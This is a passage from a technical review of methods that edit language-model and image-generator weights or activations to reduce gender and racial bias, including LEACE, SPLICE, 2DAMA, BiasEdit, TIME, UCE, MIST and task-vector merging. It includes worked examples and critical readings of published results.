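DAMA is related to linear concept removal, a family of methods that apply a transformation r(x) = Px + b to a model's activations so that no linear classifier can predict a concept, such as gender, from the result. Early versions trained a classifier to predict the concept, deleted the direction it used, and repeated these steps until no classifier succeeded. *LEACE* replaces the loop with a formula. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, deletes the directions correlated with the concept, and reverses the rescaling.

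Like the least-change edit, it deletes only one direction when there are two groups. This makes the group means equal, but a linear score can still rank one group above the other, as He and colleagues warn. If group A's scores are 1, 1, 1 and −3 and everyone in group B scores 0, both means are 0, but a random member of A outranks a random member of B 75% of the time.

Concept removal usually happens while the model runs. To build it into the weights, an owner can use one of two identities:

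- If x = Wu + c is a layer's output, then r(x) = (PW)u + (Pc + b).
- If x is a layer's input, then W r(x) + c = (WP)x + (Wb + c).

DAMA uses the first with b = 0. Neither works if a non-linear function lies between the matrix and the point where the concept should disappear. Removing a concept completely from the running vector is also difficult because many layers add to it. It would mean multiplying P into every matrix that writes to the vector or every matrix that reads from it. The constant b also requires a constant term, which LLaMA's feed-forward layers lack. An owner could add one, or drop b and shift the output by the same amount for every input.

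### Preserving information the task needs

Removing gender also damages any useful information that correlates with it. To prevent this, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) introduce SPLICE in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*. SPLICE finds the smallest change that removes the activations' covariance with a concept such as gender but leaves their covariance with a chosen task exactly as it was.

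Suppose an activation consists of two uncorrelated numbers, each with variance 1. Its covariance with gender is (1, 0) and its covariance with the task is (0.6, 0.8). LEACE sets the first number to zero, which reduces the covariance with the task to (0, 0.8). SPLICE instead replaces the first number with 0.75 times the second. The covariance with the task stays at (0.6, 0.8), and the covariance with gender becomes zero.

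SPLICE distorts the activations more than LEACE does, with a mean squared change of 1.56 compared with 1. In this example, SPLICE's change equals 1/sin²θ, where θ is the angle between the gender and task directions, so it grows rapidly as θ shrinks. If the task covariance were (0.96, 0.28), the change would be 12.8. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that SPLICE can distort activations and sometimes fails in a model's middle layers.

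They tested it on the activation that enters a language model's output matrix, using the same profession data as DAMA. They measured the odds of "he" against "she", which don't shrink just because a model produces fewer pronouns. Each figure below is the number the odds are multiplied by when a score rises by one unit, so 1 means no effect.

| Model | Stereotype: original, *LEACE*, SPLICE | Factual: original, *LEACE*, SPLICE |
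|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59, 0.85, 0.79 | 15.71, 12.14, 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84, 0.88, 0.81 | 20.20, 16.32, 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98, 0.88, 0.82 | 19.02, 7.68, 13.43 |

Both methods removed the stereotype and slightly reversed it. SPLICE kept more factual gender information than LEACE, but preserving a covariance does not guarantee that the next layer will use the information as before. After SPLICE, the factor for factual gender rose by more than half in the Llama 2 models and fell by 29% in Llama 3.

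Holstege and colleagues edited activations and did not cover weight edits. But the output matrix multiplies this activation directly, so an owner could use the second identity to build the same change into that matrix.

They also prove that all methods that delete the same directions lead to identical predictions if someone refits a linear classifier on the edited activations without penalising large weights. The choice between these methods matters in language models because the layers after the edit usually stay fixed.

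### Keeping factual gender with 2DAMA

In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) replaced the partial least squares step in DAMA with the *LEACE* formula, so users don't have to choose the number of directions in advance. They then added a step to protect factual gender and called the full method 2DAMA.

This step uses prompts about 13 pairs of words such as "king" and "queen". It keeps a direction that the *LEACE* version would delete if the direction's covariance with stereotypes is less than t times its covariance with factual gender, with t usually set to 0.05. (The paper's text states the rule in reverse, but its figure and results fit the rule as given here.) A theorem guarantees that factual gender is preserved if the two signals occupy perpendicular directions and are independent given the activation, but Limisiewicz and colleagues say that these conditions are unlikely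 to hold in a real model.

In Llama 2 13B, factual gender was concentrated in a few directions, while stereotypes were spread over many. In each of 12 layers, the edit kept 12 to 22 directions and deleted 304 to 782. It deleted more than one direction because it treats the concept as a target vector instead of a two-valued label. The edit removed about 99% of the covariance with stereotypes, but also 54% to 69% of the covariance with factual gender.

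Each cell in the next table gives the figures for the original model, the *LEACE* version of DAMA, and 2DAMA, in that order. The paper's column headings for the two ARC tests appear to be swapped, so the table switches them.

| Model | Stereotype coefficient | Factual coefficient | WinoBias gap | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.234, 0.118, 0.128 | 0.311, 0.171, 0.187 | 33.6, 22.9, 22.9 | 70.2%, 68.3%, 67.5% |
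| Llama 2 13B | 0.244, 0.098, 0.119 | 0.322, 0.159, 0.206 | 35.0, 26.5, 27.0 | 72.6%, 71.3%, 71.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.262, 0.084, 0.140 | 0.333, 0.157, 0.209 | 36.8, 18.8, 18.7 | 67.1%, 63.0%, 63.5% |

A weaker edit would also keep more factual gender, so to improve on that, 2DAMA should restore a larger share of the factual coefficient than of the stereotype coefficient. It showed a clear benefit on these prompts only in Llama 2 13B, where it restored 29% of the factual coefficient that the *LEACE* version had removed and 14% of the stereotype coefficient. The figures were 11% and 9% in Llama 2 7B, and 30% and 31% in Llama 3.

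Removing nearly all the covariance in the 13B model's edited layers left about half of the stereotype coefficient. Much of the stereotype must therefore reach the prediction in other ways, perhaps through attention heads or the unedited layers.

### Translation

Translation from English often forces a model to choose a gender. In German, "the doctor" becomes "der Arzt" for a man and "die Ärztin" for a woman. Limisiewicz and colleagues edited ALMA-R, a 13-billion-parameter translation model, and tested it on WinoMT, which measures how often translations give professions the right gender. The stereotype gap compares results on sentences that fit gender stereotypes with results on those that break them. The gender gap is the score for men minus the score for women.

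| Edit | German: stereotype gap, gender gap | Czech: stereotype gap, gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5, 3.7 | 26.3, 2.1 |
| *LEACE* version | 20.5, 10.0 | 21.6, 17.7 |
| 2DAMA, t = 0.05 | 22.6, 3.3 | 18.0, 14.6 |
| 2DAMA, t = 1 | 22.1, −10.1 | 22.4, 7.2 |

Every edit narrowed the stereotype gap, but most widened the gender gap. In Czech, the standard 2DAMA setting increased the gender gap sevenfold. Protecting more factual gender information made that increase smaller in Czech, but in German it left results ten points better for women than for men. The edits also slightly lowered the quality of translations from English. A second table in the paper gives a stereotype gap of 14.4 for what appears to be the same German edit, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

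Edits computed from prompts in one language also affected translations into other languages. Edits from German prompts cut the stereotype gap in Czech translations to 15.1, a larger reduction than edits from Czech prompts achieved. For Russian, every set of prompts narrowed the stereotype gap, but the gender gap grew from 25.7 to between 31.3 and 33.4.

### Later edits and their losses on general benchmarks

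*BiasEdit* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains small networks to produce the weight change. Each network takes the gradient of a loss and outputs a change to one weight matrix. The loss is low when a stereotyped sentence and its opposite are equally probable. A second loss penalizes changes in the probability of meaningless sentences.

In Llama 3 8B, BiasEdit lowered the StereoSet score for gender from 72.3 to 49.2, close to the ideal of 50. It lowered the language modelling score from 95.8 to 82.4, meaning the model more often rated a nonsensical sentence as more likely than a sensible one. Random guessing would give a language modelling score of 50, so the edit removed 29% of the model's advantage over guessing. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell from 70.0% to 65.2%. Xu and colleagues nevertheless describe the effect on general capabilities as little or none.

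Pan, Raj and colleagues (2026) found much larger losses in *Knowing Bias, Doing Better*, which compared BiasEdit with other methods on Llama 3.1 8B. One of these, CRISPR, sets neurons associated with bias to zero. Their own method, KnowBias, amplifies neurons that help the model recognise statements as biased. It does this while the model runs, but multiplying a neuron's activation by a constant is the same as multiplying one column of the next weight matrix by that constant, so an owner could make the same change by editing the weights.

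| Edit | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 61.1% | 76.1% |
| BiasEdit, gender | 39.8% | 42.9% | 54.6% |
| BiasEdit, race | 42.8% | 48.6% | 60.4% |
| BiasEdit, religion | 54.8% | 59.3% | 73.3% |
| CRISPR, gender | 50.0% | 63.0% | 76.7% |
| CRISPR, race | 46.6% | 55.4% | 70.1% |
| KnowBias | 54.9% | 58.4% | 73.7% |

Pan and colleagues were testing BiasEdit as a competitor's method, on a different version of Llama 3, so it may do better when its developers tune it. But its gender edit also cut ARC-Easy accuracy in another model, Qwen 3 4B, from 96.4% to 65.8%.

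An edit against one kind of bias can increase another. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tested ten models with BiasEdit and three methods that don't change weights. Across all four methods, a score combining StereoSet's stereotype and language modelling scores improved significantly for the targeted kind of bias in 20.6% of cases and worsened significantly for the other kinds in 31.5%. BiasEdit lowered the stereotype score it targeted in 72.5% of runs, more often than the other methods did, but its effects also varied the most. Some of the variation may be noise, because the test had only 78 examples about religion.

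*Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) instead targets requests for sexist answers. The researchers ran models on 25 questions about gender, once with instructions to answer in a sexist way and once with instructions to be fair. They scored each weight by its size multiplied by a weighted difference in its input's activity between the two conditions. They then shrank, deleted or reversed the highest-scoring 4% of weights in each matrix.

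Across five small models, the edit reduced the share of sexist answers to such requests from 57.9% to 24.3%. Adding an instruction to be fair reduced it to 30.2% alone and to 11.9% when combined with the edit. The edit raised perplexity by 4% to 14% and lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points. It also made Llama and Qwen worse at following harmless instructions about style. Llama became more honest when told to lie, which suggests that the edit weakened instruction-following more generally.

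General benchmarks can detect such losses only if the unedited model does well on them. *Fairness Pruning* (2026) sets neurons in feed-forward layers to zero. It calls MMLU an unreliable control for one of its three models because that model scored 25.1% before any edit, about the same as guessing.

### Stereotype scores and the treatment of people

StereoSet compares the probabilities of sentences, and the stereotype coefficient describes pronouns after invented prompts. These scores don't measure decisions about people, so a model could improve on both and still rate women's job applications lower than men's. Tests that give a model applications differing only in the applicant's group measure treatment more directly. Later sections describe edits tested in hiring.

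StereoSet's score is also an average over many stereotypes, so a model that always follows half of them and always reverses the other half gets a perfect 50. Chand and colleagues report further criticisms, including that StereoSet has spelling and grammar errors, focuses on English-speaking cultures, and contains some stereotypes that may not reflect harmful bias.

Different tests can give conflicting results for the same edit. In Pan and colleagues' comparison, BiasEdit's gender edit improved Llama 3.1 8B's combined StereoSet score from 0.54 to 0.61. On CrowS-Pairs, another test that compares sentences, the score worsened slightly, from 0.568 to 0.578, where 0.5 is ideal. Limisiewicz and colleagues cite earlier research that found weak or negative correlations between bias measures.

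Equal probabilities are not always the right goal either. If most nurses in a country are women, a model that predicts "she" more often than "he" after "nurse" will predict text from that country more accurately. Parity conflicts with accuracy here as it does in lending, although in this case the prediction may also help to preserve the gender imbalance in nursing.

WinoBias comes closer to measuring how people are treated because it counts errors that could affect someone, such as a summary that attributes a female mechanic's work to a male customer. It can also reveal a harm that a comparison of men and women misses. In the unedited LLaMA 7B, accuracy differed by only 3 points between sentences with male and female pronouns, but by 40 points between sentences that fit stereotypes and sentences that break them. Male nurses and female mechanics both get worse results, and these errors largely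 cancel out in a comparison of all men with all women.

The translation results show why both comparisons are necessary. In Czech, 2DAMA narrowed the stereotype gap but widened the gap in accuracy between men and women from 2 points to nearly 15.

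## Changing who appears in generated images

Like a translation model, an image generator often has to assign a gender that the text doesn't specify. In *Implicit Priors Editing in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Token Adjustment*, He, Zhang and Zhao (2024) generated 144 images for each of six professions with Stable Diffusion v1.4, an openly available text-to-image model. Women appeared in 5.55% of the images of a CEO and 97.22% of the images of a housekeeper.

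Most studies of these edits summarise such figures as a deviation from equal shares:

Δ = |F − 50|/50

F is the percentage of images that show a woman. The deviation is 0 when both genders appear equally often and 1 when only one appears. It is 0.89 for the CEO and 0.94 for the housekeeper. In a sample of 250 images, even a balanced model would score about 0.05 on average by chance. Researchers usually measure F with CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text. They label each image by whether it better matches "female CEO" or "male CEO", so even an unrecognisable figure gets one of two genders.

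A generated picture of an unnamed CEO has no correct answer to check it against, unlike a prediction that a loan applicant will repay. Any damage from an edit therefore shows up as lower image quality and unwanted changes to images generated from other prompts, rather than as lower accuracy.

### How a prompt shapes an image

Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until an image remains. A text encoder turns each token of the prompt into a vector c. Cross-attention layers then multiply c by two weight matrices to produce a key, W_K c, and a value, W_V c. Each region of the unfinished image produces a query. The layer compares the query with every token's key, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and passes on the weighted average of the values:

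output = softmax(QKᵀ/√m)V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and m is the number of entries in each key. A word's key determines which regions of the image the word affects, and its value determines what it contributes there.

In a given layer, a token's key and value are the same at every step and for every starting noise, so editing W_K and W_V changes how the model draws a word in all its images. The edit moves "CEO" towards "female CEO", so that more starting noises lead to a picture of a woman, but the gender in each image still depends on the noise.

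### TIME, the earlier method

Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, introduced an edit called TIME. It takes a source prompt, such as "a CEO", and a destination prompt, such as "a female CEO". For each source token c and the matching destination token c*, it looks for a matrix W′ that minimises

Σ‖W′c − Wc*‖² + λ‖W′ − W‖²

A formula computes the new weights for all 16 cross-attention layers in about 0.4 seconds, changing 2.2% of the diffusion network's weights. A smaller λ makes the edit stronger. For each profession, Orgad and colleagues searched for the λ at which half the images generated from a validation prompt showed women.

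Across 35 professions, the average deviation fell from 0.57 to 0.28 on prompts not used for the edit. The share of women among CEOs rose from 4% to 35%. Some edits overshot, with the share of women falling from 85% to 35% among teachers and rising from 29% to 62% among lawyers.

Those results come from a separate edited model for each profession. A single model edited for all of them, with one λ, reached only 0.48, because each edit also affects other professions. For example, editing "software developer" towards women produced more female CEOs.

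### Deriving Unified Concept Editing

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, kept TIME's matrices and its least-squares approach, but replaced the general penalty with a list of prompts to preserve. Their method, UCE, minimises

Σ_E ‖W′c − v*‖² + Σ_P ‖W′c − Wc‖²

The first sum covers the prompts to edit, each with a target output v*, and the second covers the prompts to preserve. Setting the derivative with respect to W′ to zero gives

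W′(Σ_E ccᵀ + Σ_P ccᵀ) = Σ_E v*cᵀ + WΣ_P ccᵀ

Subtracting W times the bracket from both sides, and then multiplying by the bracket's inverse, gives

W′ = W + Σ_E (v* − Wc)cᵀ (Σ_E ccᵀ + Σ_P ccᵀ)⁻¹

The change is therefore proportional to the requested shift v* − Wc, and the inverse reduces its effect on the preserved prompts.

UCE's preserve list protects only the words on it, and protecting them can shift side effects to other words. Suppose "doctor" has the vector (1, 0), "teacher" (0.6, 0.8) and "nurse" (0, 1), and the edit should raise a layer's single output for "doctor" by 1. With a very weak general penalty, TIME adds about (1, 0) to the weights, which also raises the output for "teacher" by 0.6. UCE with "teacher" on the preserve list adds (1, −0.75), which leaves the output for "teacher" unchanged but lowers the output for "nurse" by 0.75, whereas TIME's edit did not affect "nurse".

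Real token vectors have 768 numbers, which leaves more room. UCE also preserves each of the 768 coordinate directions so that the inverse exists. If the list of preserved directions contains only these, suitably scaled, UCE's formula becomes the same as TIME's.

### Repeating the edit until shares balance

To change who appears, UCE sets the target to

v* = W(c + α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + …)

where the a's are vectors for words such as "male" and "female". It finds the α's by trial:

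1. Generate images for every profession on the edit list and let CLIP estimate each group's share.
2. Move any profession within five percentage points of the desired shares to the preserve list.
3. For the others, set each α in proportion to the difference between the group's current and desired shares.
4. Apply the formula, and repeat until the edit list is empty.

The published algorithm subtracts a group's desired share from its current share, which would increase the share of an over-represented group unless the step size is negative.

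Gandikota and colleagues generated 250 images for each of 36 professions. Their method reduced the average deviation from 0.67 to 0.22, while TIME reduced it to 0.44, or to 0.31 with a preserve list. The stopping rule should leave every deviation below 0.10, yet only 10 of the 36 professions scored 0.10 or less. Later edits may have disturbed professions that had already reached balance, despite the preserve list. Clerks, counselors and writers became less balanced than before, and the deviation for counselors rose from 0.06 to 0.40.

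For race, they published example images but no measurements, because they did not trust CLIP or people to classify race reliably. The examples look more diverse, but they don't show how close the groups came to equal shares. They also found that attributes interact. In the original model, the prompt "a black person" produced images of men 48% of the time and "a native american person" 96% of the time, so raising the share of Native Americans could lower the share of women.

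Their image-quality scores cover other uses of UCE, such as removing nudity, but not the edits for gender or race. TIME tests for side effects, but not those of gender edits either. After edits such as making dogs green, 68% of images of related subjects, such as cats, looked normal, down from 90%. Scores on ordinary captions hardly changed, so a general quality score can miss damage to closely related prompts.

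### A weaker result with other classifiers

UCE uses CLIP both to guide the edit and to score it, which may make the edit look more effective than it is. *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (2023) tested UCE on 50 occupations with separately trained classifiers and a gender measure equivalent to Δ. UCE's gender edit reduced the deviation only from 0.67 to 0.59, and its race edit reduced the average gap between four racial groups from 0.42 to 0.40. Fine-tuning the text encoder reduced the gender deviation to 0.23 and the racial gap to 0.12.

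Besides the classifiers, the longer prompts in this test ("a photo of the face of a…") may explain part of the difference. The vector that the text encoder gives a word depends on the surrounding words, so an edit computed for one phrase may work less well in another.

### Several attributes at once

Yesiltepe, Akdemir and Yanardag (2024), in *MIST*, edit the same matrices through a single token, the marker that ends the prompt. CLIP's text encoder reads from left to right, so only this last token's vector can reflect the whole prompt. Let d be the difference between its vectors for "a female CEO" and "a CEO". MIST minimises

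‖W′d‖² + λ‖W′ − W‖²

The exact solution, which takes one line to derive, is

W′ = W(I − ddᵀ/(λ + ‖d‖²))

This is a softened version of the projections that remove gender from language models. If the two vectors have equal length, a full-strength edit moves both prompts to the midpoint between them, so it might weaken explicit requests for a female CEO, although "female" still has its own token. To handle several attributes, MIST adds one d for each combination, such as "an Asian female CEO". In practice, MIST takes gradient steps until the shares are balanced in 200 images, as classified by CLIP.

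| Profession | Unedited | TIME | UCE | MIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Developer | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Construction worker | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| Counselor | 0.06 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Average of 36 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.13 |

MIST had a lower gender deviation than UCE in 30 of the 36 professions. Yesiltepe and colleagues probably did not run the methods side by side, because most of their figures for other methods match those in the UCE paper.

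They also edited combinations such as gender with age or eyeglasses, and the resulting shares, as measured by CLIP, were roughly equal in most cases. They advise caution about the results for gender with race, because CLIP's racial labels are biased. MIST usually changed the pixels in images of unedited professions less than UCE did. This suggests that MIST preserved the content of those images better, but it doesn't show whether the professions' gender shares stayed the same.

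### Editing a token's embedding

EmbEdit, a method by He, Zhang and Zhao, changes one row of the table in which the text encoder looks up each token, and leaves the cross-attention matrices unchanged. It uses gradient descent to adjust the 768 numbers for "CEO" until the encoder's output for "CEO" is close enough to its output for "female CEO". A prompt without the edited token gives exactly the same image as before, which neither UCE nor MIST can guarantee.

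EmbEdit reached an average deviation of 0.121 on six professions, compared with 0.308 for TIME. The paper reports 0.598 for the unedited model, but its percentages for the six professions give an average of 0.72, so the improvement is larger than stated. He, Zhang and Zhao set the strength of the edit by hand for each profession, and an automatic rule did worse. They also checked CLIP's gender labels against human judgement on 100 images and found no disagreement.

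Such narrow edits have drawbacks. Editing "ice cream" to mean strawberry ice cream also turned plain ice red, and an edit to "construction worker" could similarly affect "construction" and "worker" in other prompts. An edit to the token "physician" does not affect "surgeon", whereas TIME's edit carried over to surgeons and neurologists.

### Newer image models

Most of this evidence comes from early versions of Stable Diffusion. In *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried UCE on the larger SDXL but dropped the comparison because some images came out grey and noisy. They used UCE on FLUX, a newer model, only to remove unsafe content.

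They also report that later fine-tuning weakens UCE's gender edits in Stable Diffusion v1.4. Three kinds of fine-tuning changed the gender score by 0.115 on average across six professions, and a fourth changed it by 0.057. With only 30 images per profession, chance could produce changes of that size, so the test doesn't establish that fine-tuning weakened the edits.

FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 have no separate cross-attention. Text and image tokens attend to each other in the same layers, so the text vectors change as the image forms and can't serve as the fixed c in UCE's formula. *FairFlow* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the emerging image pulls a neutral prompt's text vectors towards the stereotype.

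The balance score runs from 0 (one group only) to 1 (equal shares). For gender, FLUX scored 0.084 and Stable Diffusion 3 scored 0.113, so both models remain heavily skewed. BiasNeuron, which fine-tunes selected neurons, raised the score to 0.276 in FLUX and 0.128 in Stable Diffusion 3. FairFlow, which adds learned vectors to the activations in a few layers while the model runs, raised it to about 0.60 in both, with little loss of image quality.

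Mansi, Kori and Leofante (2026), in *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs*, report that UCE and several other methods balanced the groups better in Stable Diffusion, but produced far more images that did not recognisably show the requested profession. These methods change only the text encoder or only the image network. Mansi et al. suggest that the two parts have adapted to each other's biases, and recommend editing both together.

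### What share to aim for

UCE can use any target proportions, but its tests and most others use equal shares. The obvious alternative is to match the real workforce. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared images from four versions of Stable Diffusion with United States employment figures for 20 occupations. The images under-represented women by 20 to 31 percentage points on average, so meeting either target would require more women overall.

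As with predicting "she" after "nurse", generating images that match the workforce is more accurate but may help to preserve its imbalances. It can also mean that many users see no one from a minority group. If 10% of an occupation's workers are women, a user who requests four images has a 66% chance of seeing no women.

It is also unclear which workforce the images should match. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) used Finnish statistics and notes that some professions would fall into a different category in another country. In occupations with roughly equal numbers of men and women in Finland, only 3% of the images from DALL·E 3 showed women. Another generator, Ideogram, stayed within the real range in all five categories of occupation.

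Equal representation depends on how the groups are defined. MIST divides race into six categories, so each gets a sixth of the images. *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* uses four classes, one of which combines white, Middle Eastern and Latino people, so a model could give each class a quarter of the images without showing any Latino people. The usual gender target leaves out non-binary people.

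Any fixed target can also be wrong for a particular prompt. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) describes how instructions to diversify images led models to misrepresent the Founding Fathers of the United States. Those instructions were added to the prompt, but an edit to "senator" or "soldier" could cause the same error in historical scenes. Clear cues in the prompt can still override an edit. After TIME's edit to "physician", for example, "a pregnant doctor" still produced only women.

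A weight edit gives every user the same default mix of people, and a different mix requires another edited copy of the model. *DebiasPI* (2025) rewrites prompts instead, which lets each user, such as a newsroom editor who wants a varied set of athletes, choose the share of each demographic group. A weight edit is more useful to a model owner who wants a better default for users who never think to ask for a different mix.

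## Adding and scaling weight differences from group-specific models

Task arithmetic, which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, stores an edit separately from the model, so an owner can strengthen, weaken or remove it later. The stored edit is a task vector, the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original's:

Δθ = θ_tuned − θ₀

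Adding Δθ to the original weights reproduces the fine-tuned model, and adding half of it gives a weaker version. Subtracting it should weaken whatever the fine-tuning taught. To reduce disparity, an owner can fine-tune one copy of a model on each group's data and merge the results:

θ(λ) = θ₀ + λ(Δθ₁ + Δθ₂ + … + Δθ_G)

Here G is the number of groups and λ is a single coefficient for all of them.

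Suppose a model has two weights, (1, 1). Fine-tuning changes them to (3, 2) on group A's data and to (3, 0) on group B's, so the task vectors are (2, 1) and (2, −1). Adding both task vectors to the original weights, scaled by λ = 0.5, gives (3, 1), the average of the two fine-tuned models. With λ = 1 the result is (5, 1), which moves the first weight twice as far as fine-tuning on either group did. The second weight stays at 1 for every λ because the two changes to it, +1 and −1, cancel.

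The copies need a common starting point. *You Only Debias Once* (2025) reports a high error rate when the weights of two separately trained networks are averaged. *Fuse to Forget* (2023), an early test on fairness, gradually blended a gender-biased tweet classifier with an age-biased one. The measured bias fell while accuracy stayed about the same, presumably because blending dilutes a bias that only one model has. Models fine-tuned on different groups may share a bias, which blending would not dilute.

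### One fine-tuned model per subgroup

*On Fairness of Task Arithmetic* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues, 2025) compared merging with full fine-tuning, which trains every weight, and with LoRA. Both are ordinary ways of adapting a model, and both used all the groups' data together.

Their main test used Llama 2 7B to detect hate speech in 6,898 short texts. Of these, 3,546 concern seven gender subgroups and 3,352 concern eight racial subgroups. They also trained two smaller language models, DistilBERT and Qwen2.5-0.5B, on CivilComments, the dataset used in the Fair-IJ tests, and a vision transformer to judge whether the person in a UTKFace photograph is over 30.

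Each cell in the table gives the accuracy, the parity gap and the odds gap. The odds gap is the larger of the differences between groups in true-positive rate and false-positive rate. Most figures are midpoints of published 95% intervals.

| Model and groups | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Merged group models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, gender | 82.0%, 0.087, 0.090 | 84.3%, 0.057, 0.051 | 84.3%, 0.060, 0.043 |
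| Llama 2 7B, race | 84.7%, 0.017, 0.037 | 83.7%, 0.023, 0.054 | 83.5%, 0.013, 0.065 |
| DistilBERT, gender | 94.7%, 0.099, 0.630 | 94.5%, 0.077, 0.505 | 94.0%, 0.045, 0.336 |
| DistilBERT, race | 94.7%, 0.099, 0.306 | 94.5%, 0.139, 0.477 | 93.6%, 0.058, 0.129 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, gender | 88.5%, 0.106, 0.072 | 78.2%, 0.231, 0.297 | 81.5%, 0.102, 0.137 |
| Vision transformer, race | 85.3%, 0.363, 0.225 | 64.8%, 0.254, 0.195 | 73.1%, 0.266, 0.202 |
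| Vision transformer, gender | 85.3%, 0.269, 0.169 | 64.8%, not given | 73.1%, 0.189, 0.116 |

The DistilBERT results are the best evidence for merging. Compared with full fine-tuning, merging cut the parity gap by 54% for gender and 41% for race, and accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. But most comments are harmless, so a model can be accurate even if it flags very few. If 92% were harmless, a model that flagged nothing would be 92% accurate and have no parity gap. Merging would then have lost 27% of full fine-tuning's accuracy advantage over that model for gender and 40% for race. The study doesn't report balanced accuracy, which would better show how much merging reduced the model's ability to tell harmful comments from harmless ones.

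For Llama 2, the intervals are too wide to show which method is better. On gender, the interval for the parity gap is 0.062–0.113 after full fine-tuning and 0.026–0.094 after merging. On race, the interval for the odds gap starts at zero for all three methods. The accuracy intervals for LoRA and merging on gender are identical to four decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

Merging did worse on the other two models. Full fine-tuning made Qwen seven points more accurate than merging did, with about half the odds gap and nearly the same parity gap. In the vision transformer, merging reduced the gaps but lowered accuracy by 12 points. The lottery from the COMPAS comparison would have done better. Randomly replacing 27% of the fully fine-tuned model's answers with a constant would give the same parity gap for race as merging (0.266), a smaller odds gap (0.165) and at least 75.9% accuracy,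 since the better of the two constant answers is right at least half the time. For gender, a similar lottery would match the merged model's parity gap, with nearly the same odds gap and at least 74.7% accuracy.

According to the abstract, task vectors are a "fairness-aware alternative" to existing methods because they can reduce disparities at competitive accuracy. The caption to the main Llama 2 results claims only that "no consistent pattern emerges" of merging making subgroup fairness worse, which is not evidence that merging improves it. Merging improved fairness relative to full fine-tuning for five of the seven gender subgroups but only three of the eight racial subgroups.

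### Varying the coefficient

Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues then varied λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on Llama 2. On the gender data, accuracy peaked at 0.2, where the gaps were relatively large. From 0.3 upwards, accuracy stayed close to that of the other methods while both gaps shrank. The researchers nevertheless conclude that "low to moderate" values of λ reduce bias.

With seven vectors, a λ of about 0.14 gives the average of the fine-tuned models. The λ of 0.8 in the paper's main gender comparison therefore moves the weights 5.6 times as far as averaging would. The researchers chose 0.8 for its accuracy on the training data, although accuracy peaks at 0.2 in the paper's charts. A model owner who chose λ for accuracy on new data might pick a value that leaves larger gaps between groups.

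It is not obvious why a shared coefficient should reduce disparity. After one gradient step from the same starting weights, each group's task vector is a multiple of the gradient of that group's loss, so adding the vectors is equivalent to taking one step on the groups' combined loss. Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues use this one-step approximation to show that a group's coefficient works like a weight on its training data. A shared coefficient λ therefore gives no group extra weight and controls only how far the model moves from its starting point.

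Merging might still help if changes that suit only one group cancel out, as the changes to the second weight did in the example. Merging models fine-tuned on random subsets of the same sizes would test whether dividing the data by group matters, but the study did not include this control.

### Adding one poorly served group's vector

In another experiment, they started from the fully fine-tuned model and added the vector of a single subgroup:

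θ_new = θ_full + λ(θ_group − θ₀)

They chose the subgroups with the largest average gaps after full fine-tuning, leaving out "other". These were Asian and Native American people for race, and men and women for gender. Men and women account for 81% of the gender texts, so the gender results provide little evidence about small minorities.

Adding the vector for men raised accuracy slightly and steadily reduced the average gaps. The vector for Asian people also reduced the gaps. Adding the vector for women raised accuracy for trans women, but the gaps for men tended to grow. The vector for Native Americans left accuracy almost unchanged and widened both gaps. Adding the vector for a group on which the model performs poorly therefore may not help that group or reduce disparity overall.

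The selection of Asian people is also puzzling, because the paper describes them as consistently having the highest accuracy and the smallest gaps in the charts for race.

### A bound that assumes a fair starting point

The paper offers a theorem to explain why the gaps shrink as λ approaches 1. Suppose a model's scores change by at most L times the distance its weights move, and that some balanced merge has no parity gap. Moving the weights a distance d from that merge can raise one group's average score by at most Ld and lower another's by at most Ld, so the gap cannot exceed 2Ld. With λ_g as the coefficient for group g, this gives

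parity gap ≤ 2L(|λ₁ − 1| × ‖Δθ₁‖ + |λ₂ − 1| × ‖Δθ₂‖ + …)

The right-hand side is zero when every coefficient is 1. A similar bound limits how much larger the odds gap can be than that of the balanced merge.

The result depends on the assumption that the balanced merge has no gap. The paper justifies this by supposing that the groups' data differ only in the sensitive attribute. If that means the texts have the same distribution in every group, any model that takes only the text as input has no parity gap, whatever its weights. If it means the texts differ in which group they mention, the balanced merge's output could still depend on that mention, so its gap need not be zero.

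The paper also defines the balanced merge both as the average of the vectors and as their sum. In the two-weight example, these give (3, 1) and (5, 1). Another assumption requires the coefficients to add up to G, so a coefficient shared by all groups must be 1. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the other values in the tested range.

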